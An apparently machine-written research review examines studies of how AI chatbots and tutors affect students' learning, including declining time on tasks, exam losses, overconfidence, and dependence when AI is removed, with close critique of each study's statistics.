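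(60 − 64) − (65 − 62) = −7

This is the chatbot's effect only if the users would also have improved by 3 points without it, which researchers call the parallel-trends assumption. If the users were losing interest in school and would have slipped by 2 points anyway, the chatbot lowered their scores by only 2 points, not 7. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the chatbot, so they check whether the two groups' scores moved together in earlier terms. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but something else may still have changed for the users that same summer.

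### Ten years of mathematics practice

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compares word problems with graph problems instead of comparing two groups of students. It uses 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025 on ALEKS, a mathematics platform owned by McGraw Hill, where four of the five researchers work. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. A graph problem is harder to give to a chatbot because the student has to read a plot and move things around on the screen. Weaker students or a new version of the platform should affect both kinds of problem, so the comparison mostly cancels out such changes.

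After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less and less time on word problems, while their time on graph problems stayed about the same.

| Level | Time on word problems relative to graph problems, after eleven quarters | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% | −8.8 to +6.7 |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9 to −2.9 |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3 to −25.4 |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2 to −19.0 |

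These figures describe the end of the period and come from fitting a steady decline, which for college students was 2.8 percent per quarter (0.972¹¹ = 0.73). When the researchers fitted a single drop instead, it was 10 percent for college students and 14 percent for high school students.

The 27 percent fall could come from a small share of very short times rather than from every student working faster, because the researchers averaged the logarithms of the times, which gives very short times a lot of weight. If copying an answer takes a tenth as long as solving the problem, copying on about one word problem in seven would produce the whole decline.

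The trends were not quite parallel before ChatGPT. College students' time on word problems had been rising by about 0.7 percent per quarter relative to graph problems. If we assume this rise would have continued, the later fall is larger, at 36 percent, but the earlier trend fluctuated too much to make that assumption safely.

Comparing supervised and unsupervised tests provides a better check. Hundreds of American colleges use an ALEKS placement test to decide which mathematics course new students can take, and some students take it under supervision while others take it at home. Across 12.2 million response times, unsupervised students became 11.6 percent faster on word problems relative to graph problems. The change among supervised students was zero, give or take 3 percent. If students had become better at word problems, they should have been faster in both settings. The researchers couldn't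 see whether anyone had a chatbot open, but it is hard to think of an explanation other than chatbot use.

### Did students know less afterwards?

Students usually take the ALEKS placement test at home, practise on the platform, and then take the test again. Rismanchian and colleagues used the second test to measure what students knew after practising. ALEKS normally chooses questions to suit each student, which would make scores from different years hard to compare, so the researchers analysed only the one question in 30 that is chosen at random. They had 6,698 supervised answers to 66 questions, from mid-2020 to the end of 2025.

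The odds of getting a word problem right under supervision fell by 25 percent over eleven quarters, relative to graph problems. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For a student with an 80 percent chance, a 25 percent fall takes the odds from 4 to 3 and the chance to 75 percent. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes the result as a fall from about 80 to 60 percent, but that would cut the odds by more than 60 percent.

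The evidence for this loss is much weaker than the evidence on time. The 95 percent interval for the reduction in the odds is 2 to 44 percent, so a student who started at 80 percent could have ended up between 69 and almost 80 percent. When the researchers randomly shuffled which problems counted as word problems, 5.6 percent of the shuffles gave a result at least as large as the real one. Shuffling only among problems of similar difficulty reduced this to 2.7 percent.

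In unsupervised tests, the odds of getting a word problem right rose by 85 percent. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use can explain both this rise and the fall in supervised tests. Chatbots probably caused the rise, but the fall could have a separate cause. For instance, students who missed algebra lessons during the pandemic might have become worse at word problems in particular, and also used chatbots when unsupervised.

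If chatbots caused the loss, students may have copied their practice work and learned less from it, or they may have used a chatbot on the first test. A student who does the latter will appear to know word problems already, and the platform may then offer less practice on them. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't follow individual students from practice to test, and its data on practice times and placement come from different students.

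### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) tracks 26,811 individual students in grades 7 to 12 at nine schools in central China for up to 30 months. In June 2025, the local education authority asked students when they had first used generative AI. About 80 percent had used it, mostly through Chinese chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek. The researchers matched the answers to scores on monthly closed-book exams, and to homework scores and times from the website where students get and submit their assignments.

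Students started in different months, so the researchers made a separate comparison for each starting month. For example, they compared the change in exam scores since February among students who started in March 2024 with the change over the same months among students who never started. They then averaged the results.

| Outcome | Change after starting to use AI |
|---|---|
| Homework score | +18% |
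| Time per homework assignment | From 64 to 45 minutes |
| Monthly exams, after 6 to 10 months | −20% |
| High school entrance exam, after two years or more | −24% |
| College entrance exam, after two years or more | −18% |

The percentages are relative to the average for students who weren't using AI. Before they started using AI, future users had almost the same scores as students who never used it, and the two groups' scores moved together. The loss was 23 percent on exams that were the same across the county, so easier exams in classes with many AI users don't seem to explain the result.

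A loss of 20 percent is 1.4 SD in this study, enough to take an average student to about the 8th percentile. The SD is unusually small because the researchers averaged each student's scores over seven to nine subjects. In mathematics alone, the loss is 22 percent, or 0.84 SD. Strömberg and colleagues describe their effects as similar to the 17 percent loss in Turkey. But that loss was 0.19 SD, so the Chinese loss in mathematics is more than four times as large when measured in SDs.

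The 20 percent loss is also large compared with the change in homework time. Students saved 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5 to 6 percent of their total study time. The researchers suggest that students may also have used AI for smaller weekday assignments, and that skipping homework makes the next lesson harder to follow. Both explanations are plausible, but such a large loss from such a small drop in study time is still surprising.

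Some other event may have lowered students' scores around the time they started using AI. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* gives the example of parents leaving to work in another region, which could lower a child's scores and also lead the child to rely on a chatbot. Getting a first smartphone could do the same. Strömberg and colleagues reply that such events can't explain the whole loss, because students who didn't use AI almost never lost 20 percent in six months. The events could still explain part of it.

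The starting dates raise a more serious doubt. Students who said they had started in September or October 2022 had lost about 25 percent by early 2023, more than later starters lost in the same number of months. But ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, students in China needed a VPN to reach it, and Doubao didn't appear until August 2023. These students may have misremembered the date or been thinking of older homework apps, or something other than chatbots may have lowered their scores. They are a small part of the sample, so this doesn't invalidate the results for later starters, but it suggests that the method can find a large loss that chatbots had little opportunity to cause.

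The two-year figures for the entrance exams are also affected, since anyone with two years of use by June 2025 must have started before Doubao existed. For all AI users, the loss was about 7 percent on each entrance exam, or nearly half an SD. This figure is more reliable, though still very large by Kraft's standards.

### The students who finished fast

Students without AI rarely finished a homework assignment in less than 50 minutes, but 81 percent of students who had used AI for more than five months did. The AI users who finished that quickly got high homework scores and very low exam scores. AI users who took 50 to 65 minutes did about as well on exams as other students who took that long, and better on homework.

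Strömberg and colleagues conclude that the loss is concentrated among students who hand their homework to a chatbot. Half of the students who had used AI for more than five months did so completely. (*The 50 Percent Problem*, a commentary on the study, mistakenly applies this figure to all students.) The loss also rose with reported use, from 5 percent for students who used AI for up to an hour a week to 30 percent for those who used it for five hours or more.

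Finishing fast could instead be a sign of weak motivation. A student who has given up on school will rush the homework and stop revising for exams, with or without a chatbot. The researchers note that fast and slow finishers had similar exam scores before they used AI, and that the strongest students lost the most. This makes it unlikely that the fast finishers had always been weak students, but earlier scores can't show who lost interest later. The researchers warn against treating the link between homework time and exam scores as causal.

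It is also uncertain whether slower AI users really lost nothing. Suppose a student used to spend 70 minutes on homework and score 110 on exams, where 100 is average. With AI, the student spends 55 minutes and scores 98. If students without AI who take 55 minutes also score 98, the comparison shows no loss, although this student has lost 12 points. The slower AI users had roughly average exam scores before they started using AI, so such hidden losses are less likely to explain the whole result. Comparing each student's homework times and exam scores with their own earlier ones would be better.

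The students with AI learned more in the trial by Contractor and Reyes, where both groups had the same time limit. This finding is compatible with the Chinese results if the main danger of chatbots is that students stop studying sooner.

### Slow losses and short homework

In the Chinese data, the loss on monthly exams was small in the first month and took about six months to reach full size. A trial that ended after a few weeks would have missed most of it. Entrance exams cover several years of material, so a student who starts using a chatbot in the last term has already learned most of that material without one. Long records can also show whether effects change as students, teachers and chatbots change. The estimated loss after five months of use fell from about 25 percent in early 2023 to 16 percent in June 2025, although the doubtful starting dates affect the early 2023 figure.

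Time on task, the time students spend working on a problem, can give an earlier warning. Software already records it, and in both studies it fell while students' unsupervised work appeared to improve.

Students who spend more time on a lesson don't always learn more. Harvard students learned more from an AI lesson that seems to have been shorter than the class, while Turkish students spent longer with GPT Tutor and did no better on the exam. But a tutor that makes students reason through a problem should normally take longer than a chatbot that gives them the answer, as Rismanchian told The Hechinger Report in the column that FutureEd republished. Fasiang, writing about an experiment with a mathematics tutor, suggests that part of AI's potential may be to help children slow down.

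A company that runs an AI tutor could make the ALEKS comparison with its own records. If students speed up only on problems they can easily paste into another chatbot, and only when nobody is watching, they are probably bypassing the tutor.

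## False confidence: comparing what learners think they know with what they know

Students tend to stop studying when they think they know the material. An AI tutor that gives them this impression too early could lower their exam scores even if everything it tells them is correct. Researchers have to measure both confidence and knowledge to detect this, because a student who feels more confident after a session with a tutor may have learned more.

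### Why easy lessons feel better

In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned students in introductory physics courses at Harvard to either active classes or lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors. Both groups got the same content and handouts, and they swapped formats for the next class, which covered a different topic. At the end of each class, students rated how much they had learned and then took a multiple-choice test, as the researchers explain in TheScienceBreaker.

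Students learned more in the active classes than in lectures but felt they had learned less. After lectures, they agreed more strongly with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this lecture", according to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*. The researchers repeated the experiment the following semester and got the same results.

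The likely explanation is that students take effort as a sign that they are learning badly, while a smooth lecture gives them the illusion of learning, as summarized in University of Maine at Presque Isle's *Did I actually learn something*. Psychologists use the term "fluency" for how easily people take in information, and *Fluency in Education* reviews its effects, including how it changes people's judgments of their own knowledge. A student who follows every step of a clear explanation can easily believe they could have produced the steps themselves.

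Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, describes an experiment with 301 people by Steyvers and colleagues, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In another experiment, by Li and colleagues, people became more confident in their own judgments when an AI expressed confidence, and the effect lasted after the AI was no longer present. Koch proposes that people who work with AI judge their own ability by the quality of what they produce with it. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) similarly argues that instant, fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check their understanding.

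This is plausible, but a review of negative effects is unlikely to give much space to studies that found none. The two experiments Koch describes also concern confidence in answers and decisions, which isn't the same as a student's confidence that they have learned a subject.

The Harvard result is a strong reason not to judge a tutor by a satisfaction survey, since such a survey would have favoured the lectures. Researchers also can't correct for this by assuming that students always underrate demanding lessons. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a similar gap, with 67.5 percent of students in active classrooms agreeing that they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 percent in lecture-based ones. But in the randomized trial described in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students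 felt they had learned more in the active sessions. Surveys can still show whether students like a tutor enough to keep using it, but finding out whether they learned from it requires a test.

### Better scores, same self-ratings

Contractor and Reyes asked students to rate their knowledge of the topic from 0 ("I know nothing about this topic") to 10 ("I am an expert"). In the first session, students gave this rating after studying and before the test.

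| Measure | Control group's average | Difference with AI access |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated knowledge, first session | 4.8 out of 10 | −0.1 |
| Unassisted test, first session | 56.3% | +7.2 points (0.28 SD, p = 0.021) |
| Self-rated knowledge, a week later | 3.8 out of 10 | +0.2 |
| Unassisted test, a week later | 50.0% | +3.9 points (0.21 SD, p = 0.068) |

Students with AI access scored higher but did not rate their knowledge higher, which is the opposite of false confidence. This result also counts against Koch's proposal, because these students had just written better essays than the control group but apparently didn't take this as a sign that they knew more.

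The control group's progress gives a rough idea of how much higher the AI group's self-ratings should have been. Studying raised the control group's self-ratings by 3.2 points and its test scores by 25.7 percentage points. At the same rate, an extra 7.2 percentage points should have raised the AI group's self-ratings by

7.2 × 3.2/25.7 = 0.9 points

The 95 percent interval for the actual difference is about −0.5 to 0.3, so students seem to have underrated what they learned with AI. A week later, the expected difference is 0.5 points and the interval is −0.2 to 0.6, so their self-ratings may have been accurate by then.

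Rule-breaking on the first test may explain part of the mismatch. The share of students who admitted to breaking the rules was 9.6 percentage points higher in the AI group, and those who admitted it scored 16.4 points higher than those who didn't. This would account for about 1.6 of the 7.2 points (0.096 × 16.4). Leaving these students out reduces the effect to 0.15 SD, but even that should have raised self-ratings by about 0.5 points.

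These are averages, so some of the few students who had ChatGPT write their essays could still have been falsely confident. The AI group also enjoyed the task 11 percent more, and 88 percent of those who used AI called it helpful. The tool did help in this trial, but students might have said the same about a tool that only saved them work.

### What students thought AI had done for them

After the second test, students guessed how many of the ten questions they had got right and how many they would have got right in the other group. On average, control students thought AI access would have raised their scores by 25.5 percentage points, while students allowed to use AI thought it had raised theirs by 3.0. The trial's estimate of the effect is 3.9 points, with an interval from about −0.2 to 8.0.

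Students who had studied with AI therefore seem to have had a far more realistic idea of its effect. But they also thought AI had raised *other* students' scores by 11.2 points. Averaged over a whole group, the effect on oneself and on other students should be about the same, so the close match between 3.0 and 3.9 may be partly luck. Some control students may also have imagined having AI during the test, which would have helped them much more than having it while they studied.

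Both groups underestimated their own scores, guessing that they had got about 37 percent of the questions right when the actual average was 51 percent. Control students were therefore much too optimistic about AI and too pessimistic about themselves, so a researcher who asked about only one could have called them overconfident or underconfident, depending on which one it was.

### Overrating work done with ChatGPT

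Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked people to judge work they had done with AI. In the second of two experiments, 452 Americans answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test, either with or without ChatGPT. They rated their confidence in each answer and then estimated how many they had got right. The researchers promised a bonus for accurate estimates.

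| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Questions they thought they had answered correctly | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Area under the curve (AUC) | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The AUC measures resolution. It is the chance that someone was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means that their confidence was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both groups scored only slightly above 0.5.

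People without AI overestimated their performance just as much as people who used it, although the researchers' university announced the results under the title *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. The first experiment seemed to show a larger bias with AI, but all 246 participants used ChatGPT, and the researchers compared them with people from an earlier study by another team. When the researchers recruited their own control group for the second experiment, the difference was no longer clear.

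The confidence ratings for individual answers suggest that the ChatGPT group was, if anything, slightly less overconfident than the group without AI. The ChatGPT group's average confidence was about 85 out of 100, and 67 percent of its answers were right, a gap of 18 points. The group without AI averaged about 75 and got 49 percent right, a gap of 27. But the scale ran from "unsure" to "certain", so a rating of 75 may not have meant that a learner saw a 75 percent chance of being right.

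In the first experiment, participants also estimated how many questions they could answer without AI. Their estimate averaged 11.6 both before and after they answered 20 questions with ChatGPT, although they thought they had got 16.5 right with its help. The estimate of 11.6 was probably too high, since people without AI in the second experiment averaged 9.7. Participants overrated the work they did with ChatGPT but did not become more confident in their own reasoning, though some may just have repeated their first estimate. Nobody in the ChatGPT groups took a test without it, so these experiments can't show whether they learned anything.

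### When a plain chatbot feels like enough

A small experiment by Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, comes closer to showing false confidence about learning. They built a tool called Deep3 and randomly assigned 85 students and recent graduates in Europe to one of four chatbots. A plain chatbot gave complete answers, another asked participants to explain the answer in their own words, a third challenged them with counterarguments, and a fourth gave hints.

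Students spent a few minutes learning about an academic concept and up to 15 minutes on a logic puzzle about weighing coins. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered one open question, which a researcher graded. On the concept, students with the plain chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 and scored 1.90 out of 3. Those who had to explain the answer back rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36. On the puzzle, the plain chatbot group again had the lowest scores, averaging 1.40 out of 4, and the group that got hints scored 1.14 standard deviations higher.

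This looks like the Harvard pattern, in which the easier way of learning feels better and teaches less. But the self-ratings differ by only a third of a point, with about 21 people in each group, and Eleftheriou and colleagues don't clearly test whether that difference could be due to chance. The differences in concept scores were not statistically significant either. The paper's discussion makes the contrast look starker by putting the rating of 4.65 next to the score of 1.40, but the rating comes from the concept task and the score from the puzzle.

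There was also no group without AI. Students might have overrated themselves just as much after reading a textbook, much as the people without ChatGPT did in the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues. The plain chatbot gave longer answers than the other three, which also offered quizzes and summaries. Failing a quiz question shows students that they haven't understood, so the quizzes may have made self-ratings more realistic whatever the style of explanation.

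### Underconfidence in a statistics course

In the Tehran statistics course run by Amanlou and colleagues, students who freely used a chatbot underrated themselves on the last topic, on the two before it (by 15 and 5 points) and on the final exam (by 8 points). Of their individual self-ratings, 42 percent were more than 10 points too low and 19 percent were more than 10 points too high. Among students without AI, 33 percent were too low and 33 percent too high by the same margin.

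The students without AI were overconfident on the last topic largely because their quiz scores fell from 65 to 50 over the three topics while their self-ratings did not fall. The free users' quiz average stayed at 57 or 58.

Students may rate themselves modestly when they know how much help they had, but a study this small, without random assignment, can't establish that. The comparison also doesn't adjust for how modest students were before any of them used the chatbot.

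### Confidence in what, and when?

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked about different things at different times.

| Study | What people judged | When | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes | Their knowledge of the topic | Before the first test | Unassisted test | AI group scored higher, with the same self-ratings |
| Contractor and Reyes | Their score on the second test | After taking it | The same test | Both groups guessed too low |
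| Fernandes and colleagues | Number of answers right, with or without ChatGPT | After the task | The same answers | Both groups guessed too high, by about as much |
| Eleftheriou and colleagues | Their understanding of the task | After the task | One graded question | Plain chatbot group felt more confident than the explain-back group but scored lower |
| Amanlou and colleagues | Their understanding of the topic | After each topic | Unassisted quiz | Free users' self-ratings were too low |

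Before AI, a student who had written a good essay on gene editing usually knew something about the subject, so confidence in one went with confidence in the other. A student who uses a chatbot can rightly be confident in the essay without being confident in the subject. Someone who overrates an answer that ChatGPT helped to write has misjudged the answer or ChatGPT, but may still have a fair idea of what they can do alone.

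Predicting a future test result is even harder, because students also have to predict how much they will forget. No experiment in the table had students predict, right after studying, how they would do a week later, even though they have to make this judgment when they decide whether to keep revising.

The timing of the ratings matters because a test shows students what they don't know. Before any test, their ratings depend more on how the lesson felt, so a fluent explanation should mislead them most then. The Harvard physics students rated their learning before being tested, whereas the Turkish students did so after an exam that could have corrected their impression.

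Learners' ratings of their own understanding on a scale from 1 to 5 don't correspond to particular test scores, so they can show that one group feels more confident than another, but not that either group is overconfident.

### A better measurement

A sound trial would give the same unassisted test to students who had used the tutor and students who had not. After each answer, students would state the probability that it is right, from 25 percent for a guess among four options to 100 percent for certainty. Researchers would report bias and resolution separately for each group.

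Suppose tutored students are 70 percent confident on average and get 60 percent right, while the control group is 55 percent confident and gets 50 percent right. The tutor has raised scores by 10 points and confidence by 15, so overconfidence has doubled from 5 points to 10. An evaluation needs to report both scores and bias, because the bias alone would make this tutor look harmful and the scores alone would hide the increase in overconfidence. Resolution could get worse even if the bias stayed the same, for instance if students became equally sure of their right and wrong answers because the tutor explained everything in the same assured tone.

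Researchers should also report average confidence and accuracy, because high scores leave little room for overconfidence. A student who gets 95 percent right can be at most 5 points overconfident. It would also help to ask for probabilities on the pre-test, so that researchers don't credit the tutor when a group was unusually modest to begin with. Having students predict their score before the final test begins would help too.

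*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment with 704 people that follows much of this plan. Participants predicted their score on a six-question final test and rated their confidence in each answer. On average, people who had practised without AI got 0.93 more questions right than they had predicted, and people who had used an ordinary AI assistant got 0.53 more. The AUC, which measures how well confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, was 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with it. Neither measure differed significantly across the five groups.

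The AI users were less *under*confident, by 0.40 questions. That difference is about two standard errors from zero, but five groups can be paired in ten ways, so one difference of that size could easily be chance. The short test also limited what the researchers could learn about resolution, because the AUC can be calculated only for people with at least one right and one wrong answer. Of the 146 people without AI, 64 got every question right or every question wrong. A test of 20 questions of mixed difficulty would exclude far fewer people.

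Measuring false confidence also takes many students. In that experiment, the gap between predicted and actual scores had an SD of about 1.6 questions, or 27 percentage points. With that spread, a trial would need roughly 450 students in each group to reliably detect a 5-point difference in bias. A trial the size of Contractor and Reyes's could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more.

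## Dependence: what happens when the tutor is taken away

A student who knows they can't solve equations without an AI tutor may be dependent on it, even though they aren't overconfident. People use "dependence" for three problems. Students may have weaker skills on their own than if they had never used the tutor. They may give up sooner once it is gone. Or they may ask for help more and more often, or before trying anything themselves.

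An unassisted test can reveal weaker skills, as it did in Turkey, where students who had practised with a plain chatbot did worse on the exam. To find out whether students give up sooner, researchers must record when they stop trying. They can use the tutor's usage log to see how often and at what point students ask for help. These problems can occur separately. A student may learn a great deal while constantly asking for help, or give up without ever asking for it.

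### Usage logs and questionnaires

A rising number of requests is weak evidence of dependence. In the programming course described in *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (2026), students in 2024 and 2025 asked an AI assistant for help more often than students in 2023, but their requests also rose and fell with the difficulty of each week's work. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) covers 142,526 messages that 309 cybersecurity students sent to an AI tutor in one semester. Participation fell as the course went on, and students asked for a solution in only 3.5 percent of the messages.

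The kind of help students ask for may be more informative. Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama (2026), in *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning*, gave 112 German ninth-graders up to 40 minutes with a general chatbot to prepare for a mathematics test. As the session went on, students asked for fewer explanations and methods and more answers and checks. The change in a student's requests during the session helped predict their unaided score, and students who moved towards explanations scored higher. Neither the time spent chatting nor the overall mix of requests helped predict scores. But this result comes from 89 students who made only about three requests in each half of the session. Students also had to send at least six messages before they could finish, so some of the late requests may have been filler.

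Questionnaires are weaker still. Abdelghani and colleagues asked students before the session what kind of help they wanted. The students' answers matched their actual requests 33 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent expected by chance. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compares people's descriptions of their AI use with their chat histories. Only 12 of 52 people correctly named their most frequent kind of use.

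Some scales of "AI dependence" measure more than how much students rely on AI. Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, describe one that covers emotional dependence and loss of control, and *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes another that covers cognitive preoccupation. These could be real problems, but a student can hand every essay to ChatGPT without feeling attached to it. Hossain and Nawmi instead developed a questionnaire about behaviour. But even perfectly accurate answers can't show how well a student would write without AI, or how well they would have written if they had never used it.

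### Fractions and reading after ten minutes with AI

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied what people did after AI was taken away. (Grace Liu, who led this work, is not the Jing Liu of the Maryland trial.) They recruited 1,222 people in the United States for three online experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension, and randomly assigned them to practise with or without AI.

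People in the AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It already had access to the problem, so typing "answer?" was enough to get a solution. The sidebar disappeared after 12 fraction problems in the first experiment, 11 in the second, and five reading questions in the third. Everyone then did three more problems alone. Participants had read in the instructions that ChatGPT would be missing for some problems, but they got no warning when it was removed. Pay didn't depend on the score, and people could press a "skip" button instead of answering. The researchers used skipping to measure persistence.

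| Experiment | People analysed | Unaided problems right, AI group and control | Unaided problems skipped, AI group and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% and 74% (−0.45 SD) | 20% and 11% (+0.27 SD) |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% and 77% (−0.20 SD) | 10% and 7% (+0.10 SD, not significant) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% and 89% (−0.42 SD) | 8% and 1% (+0.42 SD) |

The first experiment exaggerates the loss. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but people in the AI group could pass this check with the AI's answers. This removed 26 percent of the control group and only 3 percent of the AI group, so the control group lost more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues used a pretest without AI for this check. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples, which disappeared when the AI did. The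 loss in accuracy was then less than half as large, and the difference in how often the groups skipped problems could easily have been due to chance.

The second experiment therefore gives the best estimate for fractions, a loss of about 6 percentage points. It provides little evidence that people gave up sooner. The evidence for giving up is stronger in the reading experiment, which was the smallest. There, the researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts in that time.

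Liu and colleagues argue that skipping measures motivation independently of ability, because wrong answers carried no penalty. But someone who has forgotten how to divide fractions has more reason to skip than someone who remembers. Skips also count as wrong answers, so the skip rate and the solve rate overlap. In the second fraction experiment, the AI group solved 79 percent of the problems it attempted (0.71/0.90) and the control group solved 83 percent (0.77/0.93), a smaller gap than the one in the table. A better measure would be how long people work on a hard problem before giving up, using a kind of problem that neither group has practised.

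Nobody supervised these tests, so some people may have used AI when they weren't supposed to. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) suggests that this is uncommon on Prolific, where Liu and colleagues found their participants, but it used only people's ChatGPT histories and no records from other chatbots.

### Hints and answers

After the second fraction experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the AI. The 82 who said they mainly asked for hints or clarification got 76 percent of the unaided problems right, while the 189 who said they mainly asked for answers got 65 percent, a difference of 0.30 SD. The answer group also skipped more, 13 percent compared with 5 percent.

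People chose for themselves what to ask for, and those who wanted hints may have cared more about learning fractions, so we can't conclude that hints protect people from dependence. The two groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest's three easy questions couldn't measure how willing people were to make an effort.

The 37 people who said they hadn't used the AI practised without help, just as the control group did, yet they got 89 percent of the unaided problems right, compared with the control group's 77 percent. AI can't have caused this difference, because neither group used it. People who choose not to use an AI that would give them the answers are probably unusually able or keen. If self-selection can produce a gap of 12 points, it could also produce the 11-point gap between people who used the AI for hints and those who used it for answers. To measure the effect of hints, researchers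 would have to assign them at random, as Bastani and colleagues did in Turkey.

### Learning a new programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 software developers, most of them with at least seven years' experience. The developers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used it before. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write both programs in full. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, in which they had to find errors, read code and explain the ideas behind the library.

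The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or 0.74 SD. (The paper reports this as 17 percent, but 4.15/27 is 15 percent.) It also didn't finish significantly faster. The gap was largest on the questions about finding errors. Developers without AI had run into a median of three errors while programming, compared with one in the AI group, so they had more practice fixing them.

A trial of this size can reliably detect only differences of at least 5.6/√52 = 0.78 SD, by the formula for the smallest detectable effect. The true effect is therefore probably smaller than 0.74 SD, but unlikely to be zero.

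Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| What the developer did | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% |
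| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI check or fix the code | 4 | 24% |

With two to seven people in each row, the exact scores mean little, and the developers chose their own way of working. Still, two developers who let the AI write the code and then asked about it did very well. The four who began with questions and ended up delegating everything are a small example of reliance growing within one session.

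The developers with AI learned less about Trio than those without it. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes this as a "statistically significant decrease in mastery", but none of the developers had mastered Trio beforehand, so they didn't lose an existing skill. The developers took the quiz right after the tasks, so the trial can't show whether those with AI would have caught up after a week of using the library.

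The trial also shows how hard it is to keep a control group from using AI. In the first pilot study, 35 percent of the control group used it anyway. In the second, about 25 percent did so despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Such cheating can hide a harmful effect of AI because it makes the two groups more alike.

### Showing learners how they use AI

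If the problem is that people hand over the work, pointing this out to them might help. *Designing Against Deskilling*, which also had people predict their scores, tested this in August 2026. Adults in Britain practised fractions with an assistant, then took a test without it. The assistant gave a complete answer only to people who asked for one. After each problem, some participants saw a short message about how they had just used the assistant, what that meant for their own practice, and what to notice next time. The researchers also offered some participants more points for using less help.

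Participants who got the feedback asked for the complete answer on about 12 percent of the practice problems, compared with 16 percent for those who had the assistant but no feedback. They were just as likely to ask for an answer at least once, but less likely to ask again on the next problem. They got about 66 percent of the test right, compared with 60 percent for those without the feedback. The points made no significant difference to either outcome.

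The feedback seems to have reduced reliance and improved unaided performance, but the evidence is borderline. The researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. With ordinary two-sided tests, the p-values would be about 0.05 for asking for answers and 0.06 for the test score. The feedback also only brought AI users up to the level of people who had practised without AI, who got 65 percent right.

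Participants who had the assistant without feedback or extra points scored 62 percent, not significantly worse than 65 percent. This doesn't contradict the second fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues, because a loss of 0.20 SD is compatible with both results. The harm may also have been smaller here. Fewer than 40 percent of these participants ever asked for a complete answer, whereas 61 percent of the AI users in that experiment said they mainly wanted answers. The researchers had also told participants before practice that the test would measure what they could do alone.

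Other experiments have found no loss. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used an AI assistant did no worse once it was gone, and those with less education did slightly better. The students in Contractor and Reyes's trial also did better on their own after studying with AI.

### Surprise, lost practice or dependence?

A drop in scores just after people lose the AI could have several causes. They may be annoyed or thrown off by the change, which should pass quickly. They may have had less practice, because the AI did some of the work for them. Or they may have become dependent in a more lasting way, and find it harder to work alone even with as much practice as everyone else.

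Liu and colleagues reduced the role of surprise by taking a sidebar away from the control group too, but losing its three worked examples is a much smaller loss than losing an AI that answers everything. Lost practice could explain most of their results on fractions. One of the three unaided problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also been a practice problem. People in the control group had either solved it themselves or seen the solution after getting it wrong, while someone in the AI group could have copied the answer without looking at the steps.

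People who asked for answers did worse on the final problems than on their own pretest, but this doesn't show that they lost a skill. The pretest had only one-step problems, and two of the three final problems needed more steps, so someone whose ability hadn't changed would also be expected to score lower.

A delayed test alone can't show whether students have become dependent on a tutor. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, cites a trial by Barcaui with 120 students, in which those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. The shock of losing the chatbot can't last that long, but students who never learned the material would also score lower, whether or not they had become dependent. Rismanchian and colleagues analysed platform records covering a much longer period, but the records don't show what happens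 to a student who stops using AI.

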